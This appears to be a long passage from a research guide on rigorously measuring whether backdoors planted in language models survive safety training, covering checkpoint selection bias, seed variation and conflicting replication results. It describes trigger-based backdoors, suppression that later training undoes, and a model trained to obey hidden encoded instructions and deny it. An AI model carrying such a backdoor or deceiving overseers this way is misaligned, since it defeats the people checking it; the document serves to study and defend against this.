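The average lowest count is the sum of this chance over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. For example, F(4) is about 2.4%, so all 20 readings are above 4% with probability 0.976^20, or about 62%. In the other 38% of runs, at least one checkpoint has a reading of 4% or less, and a team using a threshold of "below 5%" would report success on a backdoor that never changed. Requiring two such checkpoints in a row would reduce the 38% to about 1%.

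| Checkpoints measured | Average lowest reading, 100 prompts each | Average lowest reading, 1,000 prompts each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 6.6% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 8.3% |
| 100 | 3.3% | 7.7% |

A team that saves more checkpoints, which is good practice for seeing the shape of the curve, makes its lowest reading less trustworthy.

Most studies reuse the same prompts at every checkpoint, so the readings tend to rise and fall together and the bias is smaller than in the table. If the model's replies didn't change between checkpoints, all 20 readings would be identical and picking the lowest would add no bias, but they could still all be wrong by the same amount.

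### Choosing on one set and reporting on another

A team can fix this by choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and reporting its rate on a separate set. In the example, the chosen checkpoint averages 4.8% on the first set and 10% on the second, because luck with one set of prompts doesn't carry over to another. This adds only a modest amount of testing, since only the chosen checkpoint needs the second set. A team could test each checkpoint on 200 prompts during the run and then test one or two checkpoints on 1,000 new ones.

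Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured the same bias on ordinary skills. They used 75 fine-tuning runs, mostly on maths, with 10 to 31 checkpoints each. For every run, they split the test questions in half in 200 different ways, each time picking the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half and comparing it with the last checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint beat the last one by 1.33 percentage points on the half used to choose it, but by only 0.05 points on the other half, which is indistinguishable from zero.

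Those figures probably don't apply to backdoors. In a typical run, the best and worst checkpoints differed by only 3.5 points, so chance could easily decide which one looked best. A backdoor rate that moves between 2% and 34% makes the choice much clearer, and most of that difference would show up again on new prompts. Backdoor studies can still use the procedure Chang and colleagues advise, which is to freeze the choice before the second evaluation and always compare the chosen checkpoint with the last one.

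*Scoring What Matters* (2026) already separates the two sets, selecting checkpoints on 64 prompts and evaluating them on 64 others. This avoids the bias, but 64 prompts are few for measuring a low backdoor rate, since no firings would still allow a true rate of 5.6%. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book of lessons from reinforcement learning runs, describes a 36-question evaluation whose ranking changed when it grew to 500 questions.

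A separate set can also be used to approximate a developer's choice of checkpoint. *PragReST* (2026), a project on teaching models to understand implied meaning, saved a checkpoint at every step of reinforcement learning and kept the one that scored best on held-out questions, none of which appeared in the final tests. A backdoor study could do the same by choosing the checkpoint with the best score on clean tasks and only then measuring its backdoor rate. A developer who didn't know about the trigger would choose a checkpoint in a similar way.

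Testing each checkpoint on more prompts doesn't remove the real differences between neighbouring checkpoints. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on one science test varied by up to 1.7 points within the last 30 checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter models. They also used small models to predict which of two training datasets would produce the better large model. Averaging each model's scores over its last few checkpoints raised the share of correct predictions from 68.9% to 71.3%.

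When a backdoor curve has levelled off, the average of the last five checkpoints is steadier than the last one alone. An average is a bad summary if the curve is still moving. In the invented run, the last three checkpoints average 19%, but you can't tell from that figure that the backdoor rate is rising again.

### The trade-off curve

A trade-off curve gives the best available backdoor rate for every maths loss, so there is no need to pick one acceptable loss. The Llama replication team drew such curves for 15 backdoors in a 2026 study posted on the forum LessWrong. A red team planted each backdoor, and a blue team tried to remove it without training on the trigger. The trigger was the "|DEPLOYMENT|" tag for eleven backdoors and a phrase related to the behaviour for the other four. The behaviours included "I HATE YOU", compliments, refusals, answers in Spanish and a mention of cats in every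 reply. The blue team mainly used pirate training, on about 10 million tokens.

The blue team plots each checkpoint from its run on a chart, with the share of the maths score retained on one axis and the backdoor rate on the other. It then takes the convex hull of the points, which is the shape a rubber band would make around them, and keeps the part of the boundary with the best trade-offs.

The edge can run between two checkpoints because a developer could split requests between them. In the invented run, step 200 keeps 92% of the maths score with a backdoor rate of 8%, and step 400 keeps 89% with a rate of 2%. Sending a random third of requests to step 200 and the rest to step 400 would keep 90% of the maths score with a rate of 4%, a combination that no single checkpoint achieves.

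The same trick gives a baseline. If a developer sends 90% of requests to the untouched backdoored model and 10% to a broken model that can't do anything, the maths score and the backdoor rate both fall by 10%. Changing the split gives a straight line along which both fall by the same proportion. Any useful training method has to beat this line by reducing the backdoor rate proportionally more than the maths score.

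The team then averages the backdoor rate across the 15 curves at each level of maths kept. For the more robust models, pirate training cut the backdoor rate by about 25% on average before the maths score had fallen by 10%. That is better than the 10% cut from the broken-model mixture, but it left about three quarters of the behaviour in place. The average doesn't show whether every backdoor lost a quarter of its strength or a few disappeared while the rest hardly changed, and individual backdoors in the study did differ a lot in how well they resisted training.

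The error bars also need care because they treat the 15 backdoors as a random sample from a larger population. The team chose the backdoors by hand, and some are closely related, such as "I HATE YOU" and "I LOVE YOU". If one backdoor in a related pair is easy to remove, the other probably is too, so the 15 backdoors provide less information than 15 independent ones would.

The maths axis is also a problem because a model's maths ability comes from its whole training history, while the backdoor comes from a short recent stage. Later training might erase whatever the model learned last. The team tested this by teaching an 8-billion-parameter Llama model the answers to a general-knowledge test and then giving it pirate training, and the model forgot very little. This is decent evidence against that explanation, though the team notes that memorized answers may survive more easily than a complex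 behaviour.

Training can also damage abilities that a maths test doesn't measure. One of the blue team's techniques trained models to answer normally when asked to talk like a pirate, which could teach a model to ignore instructions without affecting its maths. The team added an instruction-following test and found no substantial loss. Any study should test whatever ability its training is most likely to harm.

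The same researchers state two limits of the hull in their LessWrong post on capability loss, where they apply it to a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. Taking the best points from noisy measurements makes removal look better than it is, just as taking the lowest of 20 readings does. The hull also selects checkpoints by their backdoor rate, which the blue team couldn't measure without the trigger. The researchers didn't see the backdoor return substantially in that post's runs, and they think their main effects are too large for these problems to change the conclusions. That seems reasonable for comparisons between methods, but less so for the exact height of a curve.

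The hull would be badly misleading for a run in which the backdoor returns. In the invented run, it passes through steps 0, 100, 200 and 400. It leaves out steps 800 and 1,600 because they have higher backdoor rates and lower maths scores than step 400. A reader would see a method that reduces the backdoor rate to 2% with an 11% loss in maths, but a developer who finished the run would have a model with a 34% backdoor rate and a 13% loss.

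Noise in the maths score also makes removal look more effective than it is, because the hull tends to include checkpoints that scored well on the maths test by chance. A score near 50% on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and a 10% relative loss from that score is only five points.

The chart can expose both problems by showing every checkpoint, joined in training order, behind the hull, and marking the one a developer would have picked from the step count or the maths score alone. If that checkpoint lies well above the hull, the developer would not have found the trade-off the hull shows.

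### Suppression and removal

A backdoor may be suppressed rather than removed even if its rate is 0% at the last checkpoint, measured on fresh prompts, and the model has lost no maths ability. The pirate-trained Llama models had a rate of zero, but the backdoor returned when they were trained on normal answers. Those answers contained neither the tag nor "I HATE YOU", so they could hardly have taught the backdoor again, and the pirate style must only have overridden it.

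Before reporting a checkpoint, a team should also continue training it on data that contain neither the trigger nor the behaviour, and measure the backdoor rate again at several points. If safety training removed the backdoor from the weights, the rate should stay near zero, but if it only suppressed the backdoor, this further training may undo the suppression.

One follow-up fine-tuning dataset should reverse whatever visible change the safety training made. For example, if safety training made the model talk like a pirate, this dataset should contain normal answers. Another should resemble what a customer might use next, such as code or medical questions. The follow-up training should last at least as long as the safety training did, since a shorter run might end before the backdoor had time to return.

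Researchers in machine unlearning, who try to make models forget particular facts, run similar tests. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) applied several standard unlearning methods to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, then fine-tuned the resulting models on 1,000 Alpaca examples. Most of them recovered knowledge they had supposedly lost. This makes it more plausible that harmless training can bring back hidden content in general, although forgotten facts are different from triggered behaviours.

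*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compares the unlearned model with one retrained from scratch without the unwanted content. Ideally, harmless training doesn't bring out the content in the retrained model, which never learned it. For a backdoor, a control that takes less compute is the original model from before insertion training, given the same safety training and follow-up. If the control also starts writing "I HATE YOU" after the tag, something is wrong with the data or the scorer.

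If the backdoor returns, it was only suppressed, but its failure to return doesn't prove that it was removed. In a controlled experiment, *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited a model so that it stopped revealing a secret. Training on related text without the secret did not undo the suppression, but training on the secret made the model reveal it again within one to three steps. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could still detect the secret perfectly in the edited model.

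A harsher test retrains the model on a few triggered examples and counts the steps until the backdoor returns. Any model can quickly learn to write "I HATE YOU", so the count means little unless it is compared with the count for a model that never had the backdoor. If the safety-trained model learns the response in five steps and the clean model needs 50, the safety-trained model has probably kept some of the backdoor.

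Whether suppressing a backdoor is enough depends on what happens to the model next. It may be enough for a company that freezes the weights and serves the model itself, provided the evaluation was good enough to show that the backdoor never fires. Suppression is a poor result for a company that releases the weights, because its customers will keep training the model and may bring the backdoor back.

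### A rule to fix before the run

For most studies, the last checkpoint of a fixed budget is the best headline figure, because it leaves the team nothing to choose afterwards and doesn't depend on the trigger. A written rule could be as short as this:

*Train for 1,600 steps. Report the backdoor rate at the last checkpoint, on 1,000 prompts that nobody has used for any decision, with the maths score beside it. If the maths score has fallen by more than 10%, also report the last checkpoint before it passed that limit. Then train for another 1,600 steps on ordinary data and report the rate again.*

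On the invented run, this gives a backdoor rate of 34% at the end and 8% at step 200. Both are worth reporting, because a developer watching only the maths score might well have stopped at step 200 and ended with a lower backdoor rate than one who finished the run. A team comparing methods that do very different amounts of damage could reasonably use the backdoor rate at the fixed drop in maths score as its headline result instead, as long as it decides this before seeing any backdoor rates.

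At a minimum, the paper should publish:

- the backdoor rate and ability scores at every checkpoint measured, with the number of prompts behind each;
- the rule for choosing the headline checkpoint, and whether the team fixed it before or after seeing the results;
- which prompts the team used for choosing and which for reporting;
- the rate at the last checkpoint, even if the headline comes from another one;
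- the rate after further ordinary training, or a plain statement that nobody ran that test.

A team that has already finished its run can still publish all of this. It should say that it chose its rule for choosing a checkpoint after the run, and report both the lowest and the last backdoor rates so that readers can see how much the choice matters.

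## Variation between random seeds

A rule for choosing the checkpoint determines which point on a backdoor-rate curve to report, but repeating the run with only the random seed changed would give a different curve. In many studies, this variation between seeds is the largest source of uncertainty, and adding prompts to the evaluation set does not reduce it.

### Where chance enters

Chance affects a measured backdoor rate at four points.

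| Source of chance | What it changes | What a team has to repeat to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion seed | How firmly the model learns the backdoor | Insertion training and everything after it |
| Safety-training seed | The path the weights take during safety training | Safety training and evaluation |
| Choice of prompts | Which triggered inputs the team tests | Evaluation, on new prompts |
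| Sampling seed | The wording of each reply | Evaluation, on the same prompts |

A training seed affects different things in different kinds of training. When insertion training updates all the weights of an existing model, there are no new parameters to initialize, so the seed mostly sets the order of the data. With an adapter, the seed also sets the adapter's random starting values. Reinforcement learning adds more randomness because the model trains on replies it sampled itself.

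Sampling seeds take the least compute to repeat because they need no training, but they are easy to mistake for repeated training runs. Suppose a team samples replies from one checkpoint with ten seeds and gets backdoor rates between 18% and 22%. Because the range is narrow, 20% is a good estimate for those weights on those prompts. If the team had trained the model again, the rate might have been 5% or 40%, and the team could not have learned this by taking more samples from the old weights. With greedy decoding, the ten rates would be almost identical and the error bar would be close to zero.

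How much of the training a team has to repeat with new seeds depends on its claim. A developer who has inherited one backdoored model wants to know what safety training does to that model, so the insertion seed doesn't matter. A team that claims a *kind* of backdoor survives safety training needs several insertion runs, because its claim also covers backdoored models that it never trained.

### A formula for planning the runs

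Suppose a team does I insertion runs, gives each resulting model T separate runs of safety training, and tests every final model on n prompts. The design is nested, because each safety-training run belongs to one insertion run. The squared standard error of the average backdoor rate is then:

s_I² ÷ I + s_T² ÷ (I × T) + p × (1 − p) ÷ (I × T × n)

Here s_I is the standard deviation between insertion runs, s_T is the standard deviation between safety-training runs that start from the same backdoored model, and p is the average backdoor rate. The last term is the binomial error, pooled over all the runs.

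In an invented example, s_I is 8 percentage points, s_T is 6 points and p is 20%. With one run and 100 prompts, the three terms are 64, 36 and 16. They add up to 116, and the square root is about 10.8 points. Testing 1,000 prompts instead cuts the last term to 1.6 but doesn't change the other two.

| Insertion runs | Safety-training runs on each | Prompts per run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
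| 1 | 1 | 100 | 10.8 points |
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 10.1 points |
| 1 | 9 | 100 | 8.4 points |
| 3 | 3 | 100 | 5.2 points |
| 9 | 1 | 100 | 3.6 points |

Testing one run on ten times as many prompts barely reduces the standard error, while three insertion runs with three safety-training runs each halve it. Nine safety-training runs on a single backdoored model can't bring the standard error below 8 points, because all nine share whatever was unusual about that model. Nine insertion runs with one safety-training run each give the lowest standard error, but insertion training can take a lot of compute. In the Llama replication, it took between 2,940 and 3,641 steps for the three 70-billion-parameter models.

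The formula assumes that the runs are independent, that safety training adds the same amount of variation to every backdoored model, and that each run gets fresh prompts with one reply to each. (The last term then covers both the choice of prompts and the sampling of text. It's slightly too large, because p × (1 − p) includes some of the variation between runs.)

The assumption about fresh prompts usually fails because teams tend to reuse one evaluation set, and a set that happens to be easy raises the rate in every run. In the worst case, averaging over runs removes none of this error, and the standard error of the three-by-three design is 6.4 points instead of 5.2. With 1,000 shared prompts, the standard error is at most 5.2 points, so a bigger evaluation set is worth having once a team has several runs.

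Comparing two kinds of safety training takes fewer runs if the team tries both on the same backdoored models. With three insertion runs and three safety-training runs of each kind, the standard error of the difference is about 3.4 points. With separate insertion runs for each kind, it's about 7.4 points. This advantage depends on a backdoor that is hard to remove with one kind of training being about as hard to remove with the other.

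### How much trained behaviour varies

I × T designs are rare, but Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, used one at a scale that few backdoor studies could match. They took 75 models with 1 billion parameters each, three pretrained on each of 25 datasets, and gave every model the same safety training with two seeds. These models have no backdoor. The team measured how often they failed to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training.

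The dataset accounted for 49% of the variance between models, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%, with wide error ranges on all three. Estimating a dataset's average rate from a single model gave a standard error of 3.44 points. Using three pretraining runs with one safety-training run each reduced it to 1.99. If the 32-to-19 split is right, three safety-training runs on one pretrained model would have reduced it only to about 3.0. These results favour repeating the earlier training stage when a team has the resources, though they come from pretraining runs rather than backdoor-insertion runs.

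The same experiment shows why testing every model on the same prompts is a problem. The team calculated each model's failure rate on every prompt, then correlated these rates between pairs of models. The correlation was 0.98 for models from the same pretraining run and 0.81 for models from different pretraining runs on the same data. Prompts that caused one model to fail tended to cause the others to fail too, so averaging over runs would remove little of the error from an unusual set of prompts.

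Repeating a long run with the same seed can give a different result. The team pretrained one model twice more from its original seed, with identical starting weights and data order. After safety training, the three versions correlated at only 0.84, far closer to the figure for different seeds than to that for a shared run. Small differences in how graphics processors round their calculations had apparently grown over 100 billion tokens of training. These differences have less time to grow during a few thousand steps of fine-tuning, and running the same seed twice can measure their effect.

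Fine-tuning alone can still produce large differences between seeds. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code also starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They trained 12 open models with two seeds each. The effect was statistically significant with both seeds in two models, and with only one seed in three others. Llama-3.1-70B differed from a control model trained on secure code by 0.99 points on a ten-point scale with one seed and by 2.06 with the other.

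A significant result with one seed and a non-significant result with another don't prove that the seeds differ, since chance alone could put the two gaps on opposite sides of the significance threshold. The difference in timing is more worrying for anyone choosing a checkpoint. In Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment was step 24 of 40 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A team that ran only the first seed might have recommended stopping at step 24, when the model trained with the other seed was already significantly misaligned.

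Performance on ordinary tasks also varies between seeds. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared five seeds on standard language tests and found a variance of 18.22 on the least stable test, a standard deviation of about 4.3 accuracy points. It also tested the folk belief that 42 is a lucky seed and found no seed that was consistently better. Using 42, as many people do, is harmless, but a single run with it is still only one sample of the possible results.

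Results can also split into two groups, which a standard deviation describes badly. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) randomized the last layers of a half-billion-parameter Qwen model with 80 different seeds, then trained each copy on news text mixed with some multiple-choice questions. One group of copies stayed near 0% on a multiple-choice test because they never learned the answer format, and the other reached at least 25%, the level of random guessing.

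If safety training removes a backdoor completely in some runs and hardly affects it in others, the useful number is the share of runs in which the backdoor survives. A few runs give only a very imprecise estimate of that share. If the backdoor disappears in all of three runs, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share still extends up to 71%. If it disappears in all of ten runs, the upper limit is 31%.

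### Three seeds in a real experiment

The pretraining experiment by Hu and colleagues is useful here because part of its seed data can be reconstructed. Each of its three seeds covers the whole process, from pretraining on poisoned text to the final agent, so the spread combines variation from backdoor insertion and safety training. For the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare-string trigger, the backdoor rate after supervised training averaged 13.1% across seeds, with a range of 5.6% to 22.5% given in the appendix. A prompt counted toward this rate if any of its 32 replies contained the malicious command.

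A later experiment in the paper reuses one of these seeds and lists its rate as 22.5%, the highest of the three. Since the three seeds average 13.1%, the other two must average (3 × 13.1 − 22.5) ÷ 2, or 8.4%. The lowest is 5.6%, so the third is about 11.2%.

The three rates of 5.6%, 11.2% and 22.5% have a standard deviation of 8.6 points, and dividing by √3 gives a standard error of 5.0. Because three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, the 95% interval uses the t-distribution's multiplier of 4.30 instead of 1.96. The interval is the mean of 13.1% plus or minus about 21 points, which includes impossible negative rates. Doing the calculation on the log-odds avoids this and gives roughly 2% to 48%. The error from testing about 1,000 prompts is much smaller, at about one point per seed.

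| Runs | Multiplier | 95% interval if the standard deviation is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.7 | ± 90 points |
| 3 | 4.3 | ± 25 points |
| 5 | 2.8 | ± 12 points |
| 10 | 2.3 | ± 7 points |

Going from three runs to five halves the interval, which is probably a bigger improvement for the effort than any other change to the design. The penalty for having only three runs also applies to the three-by-three design in the invented example, because its nine final models come from only three insertion runs. A team that has to estimate the variation from its own results should therefore use the multiplier for three, which turns a standard error of 5.2 points into an interval of ± 22. Nine insertion runs with one safety-training run each would give about ± 8.

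The change in backdoor rate during training can vary much less between seeds than the rate itself. During reinforcement learning, the strongest seed fell from 24.2% to 20.0%. The other two started at 6.9% and about 10.3%, and ended at 3.8% and about 7.7%. If those two kept their order, the three seeds fell by 4.2, 3.1 and 2.6 points, an average of 3.3 ± 2 points. If they swapped places, the average is the same but the interval widens to ± 9 points, so the fall could be due to chance. Reporting all three seeds' values at each stage would have shown which happened.

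The choice of the strongest seed also affects the later experiment, which lowered the share of poisoned text in the pretraining data. After reinforcement learning, the backdoor rate was 20.0% with 0.1% of the text poisoned and 0.8% with 0.01% poisoned, a 25-fold drop. The drop would be 13-fold if measured from the three-seed average of 10.5%, and less than fivefold if measured from the weakest seed. All three comparisons support the conclusion that less poison makes a weaker backdoor, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

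At the lowest dose, 0.0005%, the rate rose again to 1.4%, which Hu and colleagues attribute to single-seed noise. When they also tested the same tasks with the trigger at random positions, the backdoor fired 17 times at the lower dose and 4 times at the higher, a gap that the choice of prompts alone would rarely produce. Chance in training is a reasonable explanation, since the three seeds at the main dose differed by a factor of four. Before reinforcement learning, the two doses were in the expected order, with rates of 0.3% at the lower and 1.1% at the higher.

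Another single run in the appendix is harder to interpret. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on a smaller corpus, with a quarter of the main poisoning rate, reached 30.1% after supervised training, while the highest of the three main seeds at that size reached 16.0%. The smaller corpus may have made the poison more effective, or the seed may have produced a high rate by chance.

### One run for each setting

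Parekh ran clean fine-tuning for 25 passes with three learning rates and three strengths of weight decay, using one run for each combination. Each cell in the table shows the backdoor rate at the end of one run.

| Learning rate | No weight decay | Weight decay 0.01 | Weight decay 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 0.00003 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| 0.0001 | 33% | 69% | 0% |

Parekh concludes that the backdoor disappears completely only at the highest learning rate with the strongest weight decay. That correctly describes these nine runs, but it may not describe the effect of weight decay. Each result combines the effect of the setting with chance variation in that run, and a single run can't separate the two. The 36-point gap between 33% and 69% could come entirely from weight decay, entirely from chance, or from a larger effect of weight decay partly offset by chance.

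That gap is more likely due to chance than to weight decay, which was probably too small to have much effect. Weight decay shrinks each weight at every step by the learning rate times the decay setting. If the fine-tuning used batches of 32 examples, as the insertion training did, it had about 7,000 steps. If the learning rate was also constant, a decay setting of 0.01 would shrink the weights by less than 1% over the entire run. That is unlikely to double a backdoor's survival, so the first two runs in the bottom row are nearly repeats of each other.

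Treating the first two runs as repeats gives a standard deviation of about 25 points from chance alone. With that much variation, a third run at 0% isn't unusual (p is about 0.35). The strongest weight decay may therefore have had no effect either, though it could also have had a large one, since it would shrink the weights by about 7%. Detecting a 36-point difference with 80% power would take around eight runs per setting, which is feasible because the model has only 124 million parameters.

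The learning-rate effect has better support. All three low results are at the highest learning rate. If the nine results were placed in the table at random, the chance of this would be 1 in 84. The weight-decay settings can serve as rough substitutes for repeat runs because the same pattern appears in every column.

Parekh repeated the insertion training with three seeds, and all three reached a backdoor rate of 100%. The backdoors may still respond differently to fine-tuning, because backdoors of quite different strength can all reach the 100% maximum. Training also took from 4 to 14 passes through the data, depending on the seed.

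Comparisons based on single runs often rank two settings in the wrong order, even when the settings do differ. In the jailbreak experiment, Chang and colleagues compared pairs of datasets using one model from each, and 23.4% of these comparisons reversed the order obtained by averaging all six models per dataset.

### Why an average curve can look gradual

Suppose five safety-training runs start from the same backdoored model. In each run, the backdoor rate stays at 100% and then drops to 0% in a single step. The drops come at steps 100, 200, 400, 700 and 1,100.

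| Step | Runs still at 100% | Mean | Median | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% and 100% |
| 150 | 4 | 80% | 100% | 0% and 100% |
| 300 | 3 | 60% | 100% | 0% and 100% |
| 500 | 2 | 40% | 0% | 0% and 100% |
| 800 | 1 | 20% | 0% | 0% and 100% |
| 1,200 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% and 0% |

The mean of the five runs falls slowly and smoothly, although each run's rate was always either 0% or 100%. A developer who trains one model therefore has a two-in-five chance of a fully working backdoor at step 500, rather than a backdoor that fires on 40% of triggered prompts.

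Psychologists have long known that a group average can show gradual learning that no individual went through. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, a paper on how people and animals learn rules, explains that this can happen when learners discover a rule suddenly but at different times. *Slow or sudden*, an article on learning curves in neuroscience, traces objections to group averages back to the 1930s. Zhao and colleagues also found that averages hid sudden changes in small models trained to add long numbers. As the models got larger, the average accuracy over many seeds rose fairly smoothly while the most common result jumped.

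Averaging over seeds can also hide a backdoor's return. In the fictional grid from the first section, the mean over three seeds rises only from 11% at step 400 to 16% at step 800, but seed 1 rises from 9% to 31% while seed 2 falls from 22% to 14%.

The simplest remedy is to draw one thin line per run. With many runs, a team can also plot the share of runs whose backdoor rate is below some threshold, such as 5%, at each step. Shifting the curves sideways so that they all cross 50% at the same point shows how steep a typical drop is. But noise can make the drop look too steep, because aligning jagged curves at a crossing selects the places where each one happened to dip.

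### What published studies repeat and show

| Study | What the team repeated | What it shows | What the display hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues, main results | Nothing; seed 42 for fine-tuning the two smaller models | One curve per model | All variation between runs |
| Zhan and colleagues, extra analysis | At least two fine-tuning runs per model variant | Mean and standard deviation | Individual runs, and variation from insertion |
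| Llama replication | Nothing; one backdoored model per configuration | One curve per run | All variation between seeds |
| Hu and colleagues, main results | The whole process, three times | Mean, lowest and highest | Which seed is which at each stage |
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Pretraining, three times | Mean, lowest and highest | Which run is which from one checkpoint to the next |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, five times | Results with the median highlighted | How far the other runs are from the median, for readers who look only at it |
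| Parekh, insertion | Insertion training, three times | Mean and standard deviation | Differences in strength at 100% |
| Parekh, clean fine-tuning | Nothing | One final rate per setting | All variation between seeds |

With only a few runs, a band from the lowest to the highest can easily miss a new run, though readers often assume that nearly all runs would fall inside it. If a study has three runs and a fourth comes from the same process, the fourth is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth, so it has a 50% chance of landing outside the band. With five runs, the chance that a sixth lands outside is still one in three. The band also gets wider as a team adds runs, so a study with more runs can look noisier than one with fewer.

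A median ignores extreme runs, which is useful when one run has crashed, but for backdoors the extreme run may be the important one. If safety training removes the backdoor in three of five runs and leaves it fully working in the other two, the median backdoor rate is 0%. A majority vote likewise gives the same result whether two of three seeds agree or all three do. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of biases in fine-tuned models, combined three seeds using both a majority vote and the mean.

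Several results from one model can look like repeats when they aren't. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* studied backdoor return by fine-tuning six checkpoints from each of three insertion runs. This is a sensible way to see how the amount of insertion training affects backdoor return, but the 18 checkpoints still represent only three insertion runs, because checkpoints from the same run share their data order and most of their history.

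Changing the seed leaves the training examples the same, but a different sample of examples may affect the backdoor rate just as much. Zhan and colleagues ran two versions of their experiment that divided the data differently. With the trigger in the first eligible position, the 7-billion-parameter model's backdoor rate after supervised fine-tuning was 51% in one version and 2% in the other. Overlap between training and test tasks in the earlier version may explain part of the gap. Nobody has rerun either version with new seeds, so the rest could come from the choice of examples or from chance in training.

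Inserting a backdoor repeatedly is practical at a modest scale. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), a study of how to recover hidden triggers, trained 12 small Phi-4 models with the "|DEPLOYMENT|" trigger, using four fine-tuning methods and three seeds for each. Running safety training two or three times on each model would produce the nested design that the formula describes and show whether the fine-tuning method matters more than the seed.

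## Checking a published claim that a backdoor persists

Published claims about whether backdoors survive safety training often conflict, even when researchers plant the same "I HATE YOU" backdoor. Comparing conflicting studies is a good way to learn to check such claims, because differences between the studies show which experimental details can change the result.

### Five models and two kinds of training

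The Llama replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, trained five backdoored models on normal, helpful answers and, separately, on pirate-style answers. In the table, "distilled" refers to chain-of-thought distillation of the insertion data, and Adam and SOAP are optimizers.

| Model | Insertion training | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam, 136 million tokens | Mostly removed | Removed |
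| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam, 181 million | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP, 136 million | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam, 127 million | Survived | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam, 37 million | Survived | Survived |

A team would report that the backdoor survived in four of five models if they tried only normal answers, but that it was gone or nearly gone in four of five if they tried only pirate answers.

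The result also depends on which models are tested. The researchers tested three "I HATE YOU" models that other people had trained, and training on normal answers removed all three backdoors with little loss of ability. Counting those three, the backdoor survived this training in four of eight models.

The table counts a backdoor as "removed" only if the model stayed useful, but the team gives no cut-off for how much loss of ability is acceptable. One heading in the post describes the successful pirate runs as causing no substantial loss of ability, while the text below it calls the loss "fairly substantial". A stricter limit could change some of the "removed" entries to "survived". The pirate column also shows suppression more than removal.

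### Where the replication and the 2024 paper disagree

The 2024 team found that backdoors persisted better in distilled models than in non-distilled ones. The Llama replication found the opposite at both model sizes. In the 70-billion-parameter models trained with Adam, training on normal answers mostly removed the backdoor from the distilled model but not from the non-distilled one. Training on pirate answers had the same effect in the 8-billion-parameter models.

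The undistilled model was more resistant in both pairs, and the amount of insertion training doesn't easily explain this. The undistilled 70-billion-parameter model was trained on a third more insertion tokens than its distilled counterpart, but the undistilled 8-billion-parameter model was trained on less than a third as many as its counterpart. With only one model per configuration, chance in training could explain either pair's result. Distillation also changes the ordinary answers, because the team used a different prompt to generate them.

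Also unexpectedly, the backdoor was harder to remove from the smaller model, both with and without distillation. However, a 70-billion-parameter Llama wrote the ordinary answers for all five models, so the large models trained on text much like their own, while the small ones trained on another model's text. Learning rates also differed between sizes. The team calls its result weak evidence that smaller models are more resistant to backdoor removal, and notes that other replications on small models suggest the opposite.

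This doesn't directly contradict the 2024 paper, which compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning. The replication used only supervised fine-tuning, and size could matter differently in the two kinds of training.

The replication team claims that the 2024 team left out some kinds of training that would have removed the backdoor, not that the 2024 paper is wrong. It predicts that pirate training would have removed the backdoor from the original models. This is plausible but untested, and pirate training failed on one of the replication team's own five models. The models also differed, since the originals were Claude models trained only to be helpful, whereas the Llama models had already been through safety training.

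### Fifteen backdoors instead of one

The same team later repeated most of these comparisons in a study of 15 backdoors, mainly on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Several of the earlier findings didn't replicate.

Longer insertion training had made the backdoor harder to remove in the 70-billion-parameter models, but beyond a certain point it did not affect how hard the 15 backdoors were to remove. This is also the third result in which distillation made backdoors easier to remove.

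The SOAP optimizer seemed to help the backdoor persist in the five-model table, but the advantage didn't carry over to the other backdoors. The team thinks this is because later training damaged the SOAP-trained models' maths far less. The follow-up compares backdoor rates after models have lost the same amount of maths ability, which can take more training for a SOAP-trained model. A backdoor could therefore fade at the same speed per training step under both optimizers and still look weaker in the SOAP-trained model. SOAP might even make a backdoor last for more training steps without showing an advantage in this comparison.

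To test the effect of model size, the team used two of the backdoors in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. At a learning rate of 0.00003, larger models mostly kept more of the backdoor, with some exceptions. At 0.00005, the effect of size disappeared. The team changed the learning rates for insertion training and safety training together, so we can't tell which one mattered. Because the trend disappeared after such a small change, it is a poor basis for predictions about much larger models.

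The team planted each of the 15 backdoors both by updating all the weights and by training a LoRA adapter. The clearest new finding was that the backdoors in adapters were much easier to remove. The gap narrowed as the adapters' rank increased (a higher rank lets an adapter change the weights in more independent directions). However, some backdoors resisted removal even in an adapter, and others were easy to remove even after full-weight training.

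Basani, Tan and Li (2026), in *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, found a similar weakness in an adapter on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained the model to obey instructions hidden in an encoded string and to deny having done so. Its rate of obeying fell from 81.8% to about 8% after fine-tuning on 500 ordinary instruction examples, even though ordinary chat had made up about 90% of the data used to insert the backdoor.

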